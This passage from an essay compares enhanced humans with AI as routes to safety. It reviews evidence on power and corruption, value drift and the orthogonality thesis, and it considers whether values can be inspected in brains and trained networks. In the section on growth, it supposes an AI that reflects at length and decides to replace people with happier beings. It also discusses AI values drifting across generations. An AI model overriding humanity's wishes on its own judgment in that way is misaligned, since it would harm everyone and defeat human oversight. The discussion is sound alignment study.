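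The wish to be liked can also restrain someone who feels little compassion. One commenter under *Social drives 2* reported that she has almost no capacity for guilt or concern but is extremely sensitive to other people's opinions, and that she has learned to act kindly quite reliably. This is one person's description of herself, and Byrnes was unsure how to explain it. If it is accurate, her good behaviour depends on being around people whose opinions matter to her, which is a weaker safeguard than caring about them.

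Compassion isn't reliably safe on its own either. According to *Social drives 1*, sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant for us, so it rewards us for relieving the suffering but also for looking away. We can persuade ourselves that the sufferer is fine, or deserves it, and a cleverer person might find better excuses. Sympathy also gives us a reason to put unhappy people into experience machines against their will. Byrnes thinks most of us reject that idea because Approval Reward makes us proud to respect other people's wishes. If so, an enhanced human with strong compassion and no concern for approval could be the kind person with a repugnant plan described earlier. Vanity and decency would come partly from the same drive, so removing the vanity could also weaken the decency.

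### Whether the bad drives could be reduced

If differences in people's drives are partly genetic, parents or governments could select embryos for kindness as well as intelligence. In an exchange published by Econlib, one participant worried that sympathy would weaken in a world of designer babies. The other found it very hard to believe that parents would select against sympathy, since kindness is one of the main things they try to teach their children. But a parent who likes kindness may still want a child who can compete, and may think a very gentle one would be easy to exploit.

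The available genetic information is also poor. Twin studies suggest that genes account for about 40 to 60% of the differences between people in broad personality traits, but researchers can trace much less of this to particular variants. *Genetic enhancement as a cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites estimates from about 290,000 British volunteers in which common variants explained around 10% of the differences in traits such as how often people feel guilty.

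We can roughly estimate what selection could achieve with such information. Suppose common variants explain 10% of the variation in kindness and a test could capture all of that 10%, which no current test can do. About half of it, or 5% of the total variation, would occur among a single couple's embryos, so the predictable differences among them would have a standard deviation of √0.05, or about 0.22 of the population's. Selecting from ten embryos would again yield a gain of 1.54 times that figure, or about 0.34 population standard deviations. In the imagined cohort of 1,000, the number of dangerously callous people would fall from ten to about three.

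Parents who selected only for kindness would not raise their children's intelligence unless the two traits were correlated. If the traits were uncorrelated and parents weighted them equally, each gain would shrink by a factor of √2. The children would gain about 4 IQ points, instead of the 6 from selecting only for intelligence, and the cohort would include about five dangerously callous people, instead of the three from selecting only for kindness. This is a useful reduction compared with not selecting for kindness, but too small to replace checks on character or institutions that can restrain people. Dangerous callousness may also have different causes from the mild differences that questionnaires measure.

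Gene editing might eventually do more. Upworthy Science's *Could Biologically Enhancing Our Morality Save Our Species?* points out that scientists have changed gene activity in prairie voles so that they bond with their mates more quickly, and in monkeys so that they work harder. It argues that similar changes could in principle make humans kinder or more just. These experiments show that genes can alter motivation in animals, but not that anyone could reduce the wish to dominate other people without also changing courage, ambition or a sense of justice.

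Byrnes suspects that a brain-like machine might need a little spite, possibly only during training, even though someone who cares about a bully's victims can fight the bully without it. His reason is that people may respond to one another through echoes of feelings they have themselves, in which case leaving out any major emotion might interfere with that process. If removing an emotion has the same effect in people, a child edited to be incapable of spite might fail to recognise it in others, or might respond strangely to their anger.

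Editors could do similar damage by weakening Approval Reward to make people less vain, because on Byrnes's account they would also weaken shame, pride in honesty and the desire to help. Choosing adults for their character, as MIRI proposes, would avoid that risk.

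## What power does to people, and what restrains them now

Anyone choosing adults for enhancement would have to judge their character by how they behaved when other people could punish them, shun them or refuse to help them. A large enough advantage in ability would weaken all of these restraints.

### Law, reputation and dependence

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let foreign diplomats in New York ignore parking fines. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets over about five years. When the city began taking away offenders' diplomatic number plates, unpaid violations fell by about 98%. The drop presumably came from the threat of losing the plates rather than from a change in the diplomats' character. But diplomats from Norway and Japan had left no tickets unpaid even without that threat.

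A law deters a calculating person only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of conviction, is larger than her gain. Suppose a fraud would earn her $100,000 and a conviction would cost her $1 million. With a 30% chance of conviction, the expected cost is $300,000, which is more than she would gain. If she is clever enough to reduce that chance to 5%, the expected cost falls to $50,000 and the fraud becomes profitable. She may also think of harmful things to do that no law forbids because no legislator imagined them.

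Reputation restrains people only if others can find out what they did and judge it. In 1994, the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues had students play the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of ten dollars to give another. They ran it so privately that even the experimenters didn't know who had given what. About two-thirds of the students deciding kept all the money, far more than in ordinary versions of the game. A scientist whose colleagues can't follow her work has similar privacy even if she publishes everything, because they can't judge what she did.

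People also treat each other well because they need each other. In 1751, the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that compassion should make us treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, because rules of justice arise among beings who all benefit from keeping them. He added that Europeans had felt so superior to the native peoples of America that they abandoned both justice and compassion in their treatment of them. Compared with an extremely enhanced person, the rest of us might be as weak as the creatures Hume imagined.

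These restraints would weaken gradually as people became more capable. Tax inspectors often catch accountants who are cleverer than they are, because the inspectors have bank records, informants and plenty of time. A modestly enhanced biologist would still need technicians, electricity and people to do repairs, but an emulation that could staff a whole company with copies of itself might need almost no help from others.

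Good behaviour among equals therefore doesn't show whether people are kind or merely careful. In the repeated games described earlier, the more intelligent students cooperated less once they knew a partner was less able. We can learn more from experiments that give people power over others who can't retaliate.

### Experiments that hand out power

In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to manage workers they could not see. Half of them could raise or cut the workers' pay or transfer them, while the others could only use persuasion. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the managers with these powers relied on persuasion in only 16% of their 198 attempts to influence workers. They also gave their workers lower ratings than the other managers did and were more likely to think the workers worked hard only for the pay. Only five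 of the 14 managers with these powers (35%) wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 11 of the 14 without them (79%).

Offering someone a raise is hardly corrupt, but the low opinion of the workers is more worrying, because a manager who relies on money and threats never finds out whether people would have worked hard without them. Enhanced people who were good at steering others might likewise conclude that people need to be steered.

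MacLellan found no earlier replication of the study, and the experts he asked knew of none. He ran a small pilot with seven managers, who supervised imaginary workers solving Sudoku puzzles. He reported that managers almost never used their powers, but he counted only threats of punishment. Every manager who could offer a raise did. He also found no difference in how managers rated their workers, though a difference would have been hard to detect with only seven people. Kipnis's results therefore still rest on his original 28 students.

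*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with real money. It defined power by how many people a leader's decision affects and how many options the leader has. Enhancement would probably increase both. Of 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 were randomly chosen as leaders, with either one follower or three. Each leader made a single anonymous decision. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A generous option cost the leader 10 points and gave a follower 20. A selfish option gave the leader 50 more points and took 60 from the followers in total. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 more and took 180 from the followers.

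Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated this game at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table shows how often leaders took a selfish or very selfish option. The first column of percentages comes from a statistical model and the second from simple counts.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
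|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In both studies, leaders were more selfish when they had the extra option. Having more followers made them more selfish only in the Swiss study. Even there, power may not have been the cause, because a leader with three followers took 20 points from each, while a leader with one follower took all 60 from that one person. Taking a little from each of many people may feel more excusable, and a very capable person could take a little from millions.

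The effect of the extra option is also less certain than it appears in the table. Giurge and colleagues left out leaders from sessions too small to be properly anonymous. When they included these leaders, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that leaders may behave better if they can tell who their followers are.

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked students what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. Seventy-two of the leaders gained two more followers after the fifth decision and the very selfish option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 81% of those who gained power broke the rule they had endorsed by choosing selfishly at least once in the last ten decisions, as did 53% of those whose power stayed low.

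Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty were less selfish at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of gaining power. That effect was largest among leaders with high testosterone. If the same is true outside the laboratory, choosing honest people for enhancement would give a programme a better start, but it wouldn't make it safe to give them power.

DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), which studied moral identity, meaning how important it is to people to be fair, kind and so on. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, they tested 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. Some participants wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. The undergraduates then shared a pool of 500 points. Each could take up to ten to improve their odds of winning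 $100, but the pool could run out if people took too many. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5, and those with a strong one about 5.5. The survey of working adults also linked feeling powerful to more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less in those with a strong one.

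But remembering power is different from having it, and participants may guess from the essay task what the experimenter expects. Bendahan and colleagues distrust such methods for these reasons, citing a review of power research by Sturm and Antonakis (2014), *Interpersonal Power*. Some well-known results of this kind have also failed to replicate. In 2006, the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had written about having power became worse at seeing other people's points of view. In 2016, the Many Labs 3 project repeated one of their experiments with more than 2,000 students at 20 sites and found no such effect.

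The two studies of character don't quite contradict each other, because one measured honesty and the other measured moral identity. But Bendahan and colleagues gave people real power and real money, so their discouraging result deserves more weight.

### Does power change people, reveal them or attract them?

Powerful people might behave badly because power has changed them or because it lets them do what they always wanted. Another possibility is that people who want to mistreat others seek out power.

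The experiments that assigned power at random can rule out this last explanation for their own results, but they can't easily separate the first two. A leader who takes 150 points when a new option appears may have been willing to take them all along. The best evidence of change comes from Giurge and colleagues, who told leaders how many followers they had, then tested the leaders' moral reasoning before any money was divided. The test used unrelated dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a fatal overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to principles of justice and the common good, scoring about 7 points lower on a scale where the average was 39. They had nothing to gain by this, so existing greed can't easily explain it. But this is one modest effect in one experiment, and the researchers found only suggestive evidence that it led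 to more selfish choices.

Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* argues that people's traits guide how they use power, which does not simply corrupt them. DeCelles and colleagues' results fit this, as does an older experiment that MacLellan describes, in which students divided work between themselves and absent partners. Those who saw relationships as exchanges gave more of the work to their partners, while those who cared about other people's needs took on more themselves. Culture also matters, since in a study Nautilus describes, feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish and Asian Americans less selfish.

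The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is the best-known example of power supposedly changing people. Philip Zimbardo assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison and stopped the experiment after six days because the guards were abusing the prisoners. But the experimenters had encouraged the guards to be tough, and the volunteers may have been unusual. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* points out that a small group of young men could not represent the whole range of human personality. In 2007, the psychologists Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two versions of a newspaper advertisement, one for "a psychological study of prison life" and one without the words "of prison life". People who answered the prison version scored higher on aggression, narcissism and social dominance and lower on empathy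 than people who answered the other. Roles that offer power over others may therefore attract people who are more likely to abuse it.

An enhancement programme would need different protections against each of these. To avoid attracting the wrong people, its organisers could approach candidates who had not applied. To find out whether power would reveal hidden motives, they could first give candidates real but limited power and watch what they did with it. Institutions use term limits to protect themselves against people whom power changes. A programme could limit how long an enhanced person runs a laboratory, but it couldn't take back her intelligence when her term ended.

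It might also help to give enhanced people freedom without giving them subordinates. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and attributes antisocial behaviour to the first but not the second. A scientist can choose her own problems and working hours without deciding anybody else's pay. Freedom without power over others would be harder to arrange if she were designing a superintelligence, because her decisions could affect everyone alive even if she had no staff.

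### Persson and Savulescu against Harris

An enhanced person could also do enormous harm without holding any office. Persson and Savulescu warned of this danger in their 2008 paper *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity*, arguing that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Almost anyone with a car could kill several pedestrians, but few of us will ever have the chance to save as many lives. Science increases our power to do both and is gradually bringing weapons that could kill millions within reach of small groups, a process that cognitive enhancement would speed up.

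Their greatest worry was what they call ultimate harm, an event that would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. No later benefit could make up for it, and a single capable person who wanted to cause it could do so. They concluded that faster scientific progress makes things worse in one respect until someone also finds effective ways to improve people's moral character. They thought drugs or genetic treatments might help, because altruism and the sense of fairness have a biological basis.

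The risk of such harm depends heavily on how many people are able to cause it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of them causes a catastrophe each year. If 1,000 people have the ability, the yearly risk is about 0.1%. With 100,000 people it is about 10%, and with 10 million a catastrophe is almost certain within the year. Making everybody slightly kinder might do little to lower these figures, because the danger comes from the rare people who would use the ability.

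The British philosopher John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that a treatment that made people unable to do wrong would take away a freedom without which there is no virtue in doing right. He also thought nobody could simply remove the dispositions that lead people to wickedness, because people need those same dispositions for any kind of moral life. In his view, reasoning and education are the best moral enhancers, since a great deal of harm comes from false beliefs and thoughtlessness. On that view, making people cleverer would be one way to make them better. Persson and Savulescu answered that someone made kinder by a treatment would be no less free than someone born kind.

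Harris's appeal to reason is convincing about harm that people do by mistake, but much less convincing about harm they intend. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had recruited several well-educated scientists. Two years earlier, it had sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo but used a harmless vaccine strain, a mistake that cleverer members might not have made.

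*HIA and X-risk part 1* also starts from the idea that harming is easier than helping, but concludes that extra intelligence favours people with good aims. The two arguments apply to different dangers. Extra intelligence mainly helps defenders when people of ordinary ability can already cause the harm, but it creates new attackers when the harm is just beyond ordinary ability, as making a deadly new virus may still be for most people. AI could be either kind of danger. Many engineers are already working towards a superintelligence, but a few brilliant people might find a way to build one cheaply and in secret.

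### An advocate's list of dangers

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote *HIA and X-risk part 1*, supports enhancement, but he also listed every way he could think of that it might make a disaster with AI more likely. He explains in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that he was looking for reasons that could change his mind. Many of the entries misrepresent or overstate what he believes, he says, but some give him "real pause".

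One of these dangers is that society's ways of shaping people were made for ordinary minds. Adults might be worse at teaching enhanced children values, understanding what they are doing, or noticing when they are lying or mistaken. Adults might also be unable to punish these children effectively or give them sympathetic company. Enhanced people might see how badly we run the world and decide it needs an urgent and reckless shake-up.

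Benson-Tilsen also uses this worry against the reversal test, which supported a small increase in intelligence because the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one. Our laws and customs have adapted to the abilities people have now, and would fit less well if those abilities changed quickly. So the present level could be the safest for now, and that would not be a coincidence. This is an argument for raising intelligence slowly rather than for never raising it.

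The first people to use enhancement might also be unusually willing to break rules. If most of the world disapproved of the treatment, those who used it anyway might tend to be overconfident, selfish or dismissive of warnings about other technologies. Parents who chose it might be especially inclined to enlist their children in a cause, and governments that defied a ban on enhancement might also defy limits on AI. Persecution could also make enhanced people reckless. These concerns should fade if the treatment becomes ordinary. The first parents to use in vitro fertilisation also defied widespread disapproval, but later studies found their children much like other children.

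Another danger is ability without wisdom. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, it wouldn't do much damage, but with the strength alone the result would be disastrous. A treatment aimed at IQ, which is easier to measure than wisdom, might similarly raise people's ability without making them wiser. A commenter on the essay called this the strongest argument against enhancement. The argument applies better to an adult who gains 50 IQ points in a year than to someone enhanced as an embryo, who would have a whole childhood to learn to handle her abilities.

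In his essay, Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone. He thinks that restricting it to morally good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught, particularly if enhancement relied on genetic methods that parents were already using to prevent disease. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose visibly altruistic people. If Benson-Tilsen is right about access, they could still select who works in the alignment institute, but they would have no control over the equally clever people outside it.

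### Whether enhanced people could check one another

Those clever people outside the institute might help restrain an enhanced person. Many of the restraints discussed so far fail because nobody is able enough to understand what she is doing, but other enhanced people would be. They could audit her accounts, repeat her experiments and shun her if she lied, so each of them would again be living among equals.

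How well people restrain one another depends on how independent they are. Suppose a scientist in a group of eleven is planning something terrible, and each of the other ten has a 30% chance of noticing and reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But if they share the same teachers, assumptions and loyalty to the group, so that either all ten report it or none does, the chance is only 30%.

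Benson-Tilsen fears something like the second case. An early cohort who had gained a great deal from enhancement might form a close community whose members made the same mistakes and rarely criticised each other. Society might then trust them too much because they all agreed. Copies of a single emulation would be an extreme example, since they would begin with the same blind spots. A programme could reduce the danger by enhancing people from rival countries, professions and schools of thought, and by keeping some of them outside the institute as inspectors.

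Mutual checks also fail if one person gets far ahead, because the others can then check her no better than we can. This could happen quickly with emulations, which can run at different speeds, but would happen slowly with embryos. The first cohort would be adults for years before anyone else equally able grew up to check them, although they could check each other.

Even a perfect balance of power among enhanced people might not protect anyone else. Magna Carta, which England's barons forced King John to accept in 1215, protected barons and other free men from the king but did little for the unfree peasants who made up a large part of the population. Enhanced people might likewise keep strict rules among themselves and agree to ignore the rest of us. Ordinary people would need something that enhanced people could not easily take from them, such as votes, property or allies among the enhanced.

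Finally, checks take time, so colleagues can stop a slow attempt to seize power but can't reverse the release of a deadly virus. Punishing the culprit afterwards wouldn't save the victims. Enhancing more people therefore makes it harder for any one of them to rule the world, but it also increases the number who could destroy it. A small, closely supervised group would be less likely to include someone who wanted to destroy the world, but its members could more easily seize control of it together.

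## Whether greater intelligence changes what a person values

Enhanced people could trust one another more easily if they all kept caring about the same things. But thinking can change what someone cares about even if her drives and circumstances stay the same, as when a person reads about factory farming and becomes a vegan. The changes that matter here are to her final values, the things she wants for their own sake. Some writers think intelligence and final values vary independently. Others expect better reasoning to improve people's values, or to unsettle them in ways nobody can predict.

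### Intelligence and goals as independent

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which is useful whatever the end is. A being that wanted only to count the grains of sand on a beach would count them better if it were smarter, but that wouldn't make it want to stop. Bostrom finds support in David Hume, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. On this view, a man who learns that mosquito nets save lives will buy some for strangers only if he already wants something that buying them would achieve.

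Bostrom argues that a being could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral truths, even if such truths exist and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache next Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but it wouldn't stop him from being a brilliant planner.

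The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible in our universe. Danaher notes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) that Bostrom supposes only that someone *could* program an AI with stable, overriding goals. We can't infer from these claims what would happen to a particular woman's values if doctors made her smarter. Even if minds at any level of intelligence can have almost any values, the process of raising her intelligence could still change hers.

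So if the thesis is right, we shouldn't infer that someone is kind because she is brilliant, but it doesn't follow that she will keep the values she has. Bostrom himself observes that people often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists "the messy case of human motivations" as one of four places he looks for weaknesses in the framework.

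Bostrom also thinks that human minds lie very close together among all possible minds. For example, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had very different personalities but nearly identical brains. This claim supports MIRI's appeal to shared biology, at least for modest enhancement, but it doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis.

### Whether better reasoning improves values

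One reason to hope that cleverer people would have better values is that many moral errors involve bad reasoning. Slave owners told themselves that slaves were content or unfit for freedom, and anyone who saw that this was false lost an excuse for slavery. There is also some evidence from psychology. In 2008, Ian Deary and colleagues reported that British children who scored higher on intelligence tests at age ten held less racist views at 30 and were more supportive of working women.

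But clever children may just be quicker to absorb the opinions of educated people around them. Jean Bodin, one of the most able political thinkers in sixteenth-century France, published a book in 1580 urging judges to be harsher towards witches.

People may also reach better conclusions without acting on them. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60% of the ethicists thought it was bad to eat meat regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet the ethicists were not detectably less likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal.

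*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that values might lag behind ability. Technical research often stalls until someone has a difficult idea, which smarter people can supply. Changing a society's values depends more on patient persuasion and on people taking time to decide what they care about, so extra intelligence would speed it up less.

### Whether it unsettles them

Even if reasoning does change values, it may not improve them. One forum commenter thought enhancement could affect people more strongly than any psychedelic drug, and feared that drastic new realisations would lead an enhanced person to revise her character unpredictably. The commenter thought such changes might be easier to smooth out in a human than in an AI, but did not expect this to happen automatically.

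In another discussion, a participant raised the possibility that after enough reflection, both humans and AIs would conclude that they should be selfish and cooperate only with other powerful agents. This would be disastrous for anyone too weak to be worth cooperating with. Byrnes replied that he could hardly believe reflection would stop him caring about friendship and compassion, since innate drives underlie what people want. If he is right, reasoning could change a person's values only so much while those drives stayed the same. But he added that whom people have these feelings for is a separate question, and that someone could reason her way to feeling compassion for a different set of creatures.

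### How thinking changes a value

A person may discover that something she values doesn't exist in the form she imagined. A nun who loses her faith, for example, can't go on serving God. She might decide that what she really cared about was the poor people she helped, or she might decide that nothing matters. Her old values don't determine which, because she formed them on the assumption that God exists. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a happier case, in which a man called Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He learns that there are no such beings, but his wish to stop hating grows stronger. An extremely enhanced person might find that some of our most basic ideas, such as the idea of a person, don't match the world either, and she would then have to decide what to care about instead.

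Values also change when people notice that two of them conflict. Someone who loves animals and eats bacon can become consistent by giving up bacon or by caring less about pigs. In 2010, the psychologist Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave people either dried beef or nuts to eat and then asked which animals deserved moral concern. Those who had eaten the beef chose fewer animals. A more intelligent person would notice more conflicts of this kind, but wanting to be consistent wouldn't by itself lead them to choose the kinder resolution.

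New technology can offer people choices that none of their ancestors faced. Most of us believe that every adult should have one vote, but if a woman makes 1,000 copies of her emulation before an election, that belief doesn't settle how many votes the copies should have in total. Artificial bliss raises a similar difficulty. A forum participant thought it plausible that people would eventually want to live in it, but gave two reasons for not choosing it yet: we might still find a good reason to refuse, and anyone who waited could have more of it later, and more safely. The participant expected that, in time, neither reason would apply.

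Finally, people may change their values on purpose. An agent that plans ahead normally has a reason to protect its final goals, so a mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to them, even if it made her happier. But Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal so that others can trust its promises, or because others have preferences about what its goals should be. It might want to become more compassionate. It might even discard a goal that hardly ever matters, to avoid having to store it. People already do something similar when they don't particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake.

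### Why emulations are a special case

People with ordinary brains have only slow and unreliable ways to change their own values, such as therapy or joining a monastery. Engineers could edit a brain emulation directly, run it faster and copy it. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen considers value drift much more likely with emulation than with the other methods.

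A brain emulation's values could be damaged before anyone tried to improve it. The structures beneath the cortex are especially important for values, and they are more varied than the cortex, so modeling them accurately would take much more research. Engineers would fill in many of the missing details by trial and error. This process would include no substitute for the human childhood that shaped the original person's values.

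A reader of the overview objected that nobody knows how to increase intelligence while preserving values, in humans or AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that the methods other than emulation start with a human and change her only slightly. Her skull also limits how capable she can become, and she can't rewire her neurons by thinking about them, whereas an emulation would have neither limit.

Selecting among edited copies could change an emulation's values even if nobody intended it. Suppose engineers make 100 copies, edit each one at random and keep the copy that solves research problems fastest. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If speed correlates at 0.2 with unscrupulousness among the edited copies, the chosen copy will on average be 0.2 × 2.5, or 0.5 standard deviations less scrupulous than the original emulation. After ten rounds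 with the same spread each time, the average drop would total 5 standard deviations.

Running an emulation faster would give its values more time to change. At 1,000 times the speed of a brain, it would live through 25 years in about nine days, and its old friends could hardly hold a conversation with it during that time. One defender of uploading is confident that an emulation would care at least a little about the original person, but expects it to drift away from her over time unless it keeps studying her to remember what she wants.

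### What history shows

Millidge argues that human values have shifted even without enhancement. Our values differ greatly from those of almost every past society, and most of those societies would see ours as a massive regression. A medieval bishop, for instance, would be appalled that we let heretics lead others to hell. We call such changes progress, but an AI whose values had strayed from ours would presumably approve of its new values too. Millidge concludes that we have no strong evidence that human values would carry over well to radically new conditions.

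If Millidge is also right that our morality is mainly cultural, MIRI's appeal to shared biology is weaker, because people with much the same brains have both practiced slavery and abolished it. Enhanced people who grew up mainly among other enhanced people might learn their morals from one another rather than from us.

Some basic values have been more stable than Millidge's argument suggests. In 2019, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues examined accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives and returning favours. The judgements were favourable in 961 of 962 cases. Views about who deserves such treatment, however, have varied enormously. An enhanced person could therefore keep all these values but apply them only to other enhanced people.

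History also provides little evidence about the effect of intelligence itself. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade through much of the twentieth century, while attitudes to race and sex changed greatly in many countries. But people also became richer and spent longer at school, which could explain the change in attitudes, and it is not clear how much of the rise in scores reflects greater intelligence.

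### Growth and coherent extrapolated volition

Optimists can reply that a change in values isn't always a loss. We might call it growth if people change their values by learning and reflecting, and endorse how it happened. Yudkowsky is chilled by how recently Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and he wonders which of our habits will horrify our descendants. Dale and Saad likewise think that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

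Yudkowsky tried to specify which changes should count. He proposed that a powerful AI should work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. The AI would rely on these predicted wishes where they agreed, and it would make its predictions as people would want it to. He presented this as a starting point that could be replaced if the AI predicted that people would want something better under these conditions.

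Yudkowsky's example again involves Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, therefore does not include killing Steve.

Enhancement would meet only some of these conditions. A smarter person thinks faster and soon knows more, but that doesn't make her more like the person she wished to be, and she may grow apart from everyone else. Yudkowsky says the AI should not predict what a person would become alone in a padded cell. A single emulation running 1,000 times faster than its friends would be similarly isolated.

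Yudkowsky also warns people against acting on their own guesses about what others would want. He thinks that in everyday life a helper should go no further than a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at such predictions and too inclined to meddle. An enhanced person would break this rule if she imposed a plan on us on the grounds that we would approve of it if we were as clever as she is. Yudkowsky wanted even his imagined AI to be cautious about wishes that people today couldn't understand. Such wishes might justify preventing something, but would seldom justify making something happen.

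One reader asked why an AI should predict what humanity will want in 1,000 years when it could wait and ask. By then, people's values might have changed through accident or manipulation, and the conditions are meant to exclude such changes.

### Whether the same reply excuses an AI

Millidge objects that people who defend changes in human values often assume that whatever future humans come to value must be right. If we assume this about humans, he sees no reason not to assume it about AI. Suppose an AI that cares about people reflects for a long time and concludes that it should replace them with happier beings. It endorses its own reasoning, just as a kind person with a repugnant plan would endorse hers. If an agent's own approval is enough to make a change in its values count as growth, then both the AI and the person have grown.

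We could instead ask whether the earlier self would have endorsed the process in advance, knowing how it worked. This test would rule out brainwashing, and probably the contest among edited copies. But an AI could also pass it if it began with decent values and changed them only by learning facts and resolving contradictions. An AI that began by caring only about paperclips could reflect just as flawlessly, and it would end up with a better plan for making them. The appeal to growth therefore applies equally to humans and AI if they start with equally good values. Anyone who trusts humans more has to rely on some other difference, such as better starting values or drives that keep human reasoning within limits.

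Coherent extrapolated volition is a harder test to meet, because it depends on what humanity would agree about rather than on what one thinker approves of. Under this test, neither an enhanced genius nor an AI would have permission to impose conclusions that most people would reject after reflection. But nobody knows how to calculate coherent extrapolated volition, so in practice we would have to trust someone's claim about what it was.

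Byrnes suggests that we might endorse a process without knowing where it will lead, as we already do with our descendants. Nobody knows what the next generation will choose, but most people are content to leave the future to it. A participant in the discussion replied that this is tolerable only because later generations have been able to correct earlier ones' mistakes. People with far greater abilities might make their values permanent, and so might an AI.

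### Many small steps

Even if each generation approves of the next, the first might find the values of the last horrifying. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrated this with our fish ancestors. Each generation differed only slightly from its parents and might have said that it had passed on its goals. Hundreds of millions of years later, their descendants care about worshipping Jesus and increasing the prestige of their nations. The commenter was worried about successive generations of AI, but values could drift in the same way if enhanced people designed their own successors.

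Suppose that each generation's opinions about possible futures have a correlation of 0.95 with its parents' opinions, and that the changes in each generation are independent of earlier ones. After *n* generations, the correlation with the first generation's opinions is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.60 after ten generations, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. Each generation would agree with its parents about almost everything, but the fiftieth generation's opinions would be almost unrelated to the first's. Fifty generations would take 1,250 years at 25 years each, but emulations running 1,000 times faster could go through them in 15 months.

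The calculation assumes that nothing pulls values back towards where they started. If every generation has the same innate compassion and wish for approval, those drives might keep correcting changes in values so that the changes don't accumulate. This would work only as long as nobody altered the drives, which is another reason to worry more about emulations than about children whose parents selected embryos only for intelligence.

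An enhancement programme could compare each new cohort with the first as well as with the one before it. But if the first cohort could veto any change it disliked, it would block improvements too, just as the Athenians of Aristotle's time would have vetoed the abolition of slavery. Another forum writer thinks it would obviously be foolish to lock in today's values, but warns that random drift is also likely to make some arbitrary set of values permanent. The programme could compromise by letting the first cohort delay a change but not forbid it, which would allow time to hear the arguments on both sides.

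## How far a brain and a trained network can be inspected and corrected

Comparing each cohort of enhanced people with the first would protect their values only if someone could detect a change and undo it. Millidge thinks developers can detect and undo such changes far better in a trained network than anyone can in a brain. The argument from enhanced humans to AI requires that AI be at least as easy to study as a brain, which is true if Millidge is right. He compares the two in six ways, and evidence from 2026 supports some of these comparisons better than others.

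### Knowing how it learns

Developers write the program that trains a network, and they decide what to reward, which data to use and how each error should change the network's connections. Millidge expects people to know as much about AGI, including roughly where in its design to look for its values. Neuroscientists know the brain's learning rules in far less detail.

A programme that worked on embryos would control only the genome, so it would also have to know how thousands of genetic variants affect character. Millidge thinks this is about as hard as predicting what a network will learn from its training. The genetic effects are harder to study, because geneticists mostly look for correlations among existing people, few of whom are extreme in any trait, while developers can train a second network with one thing changed and compare the two.

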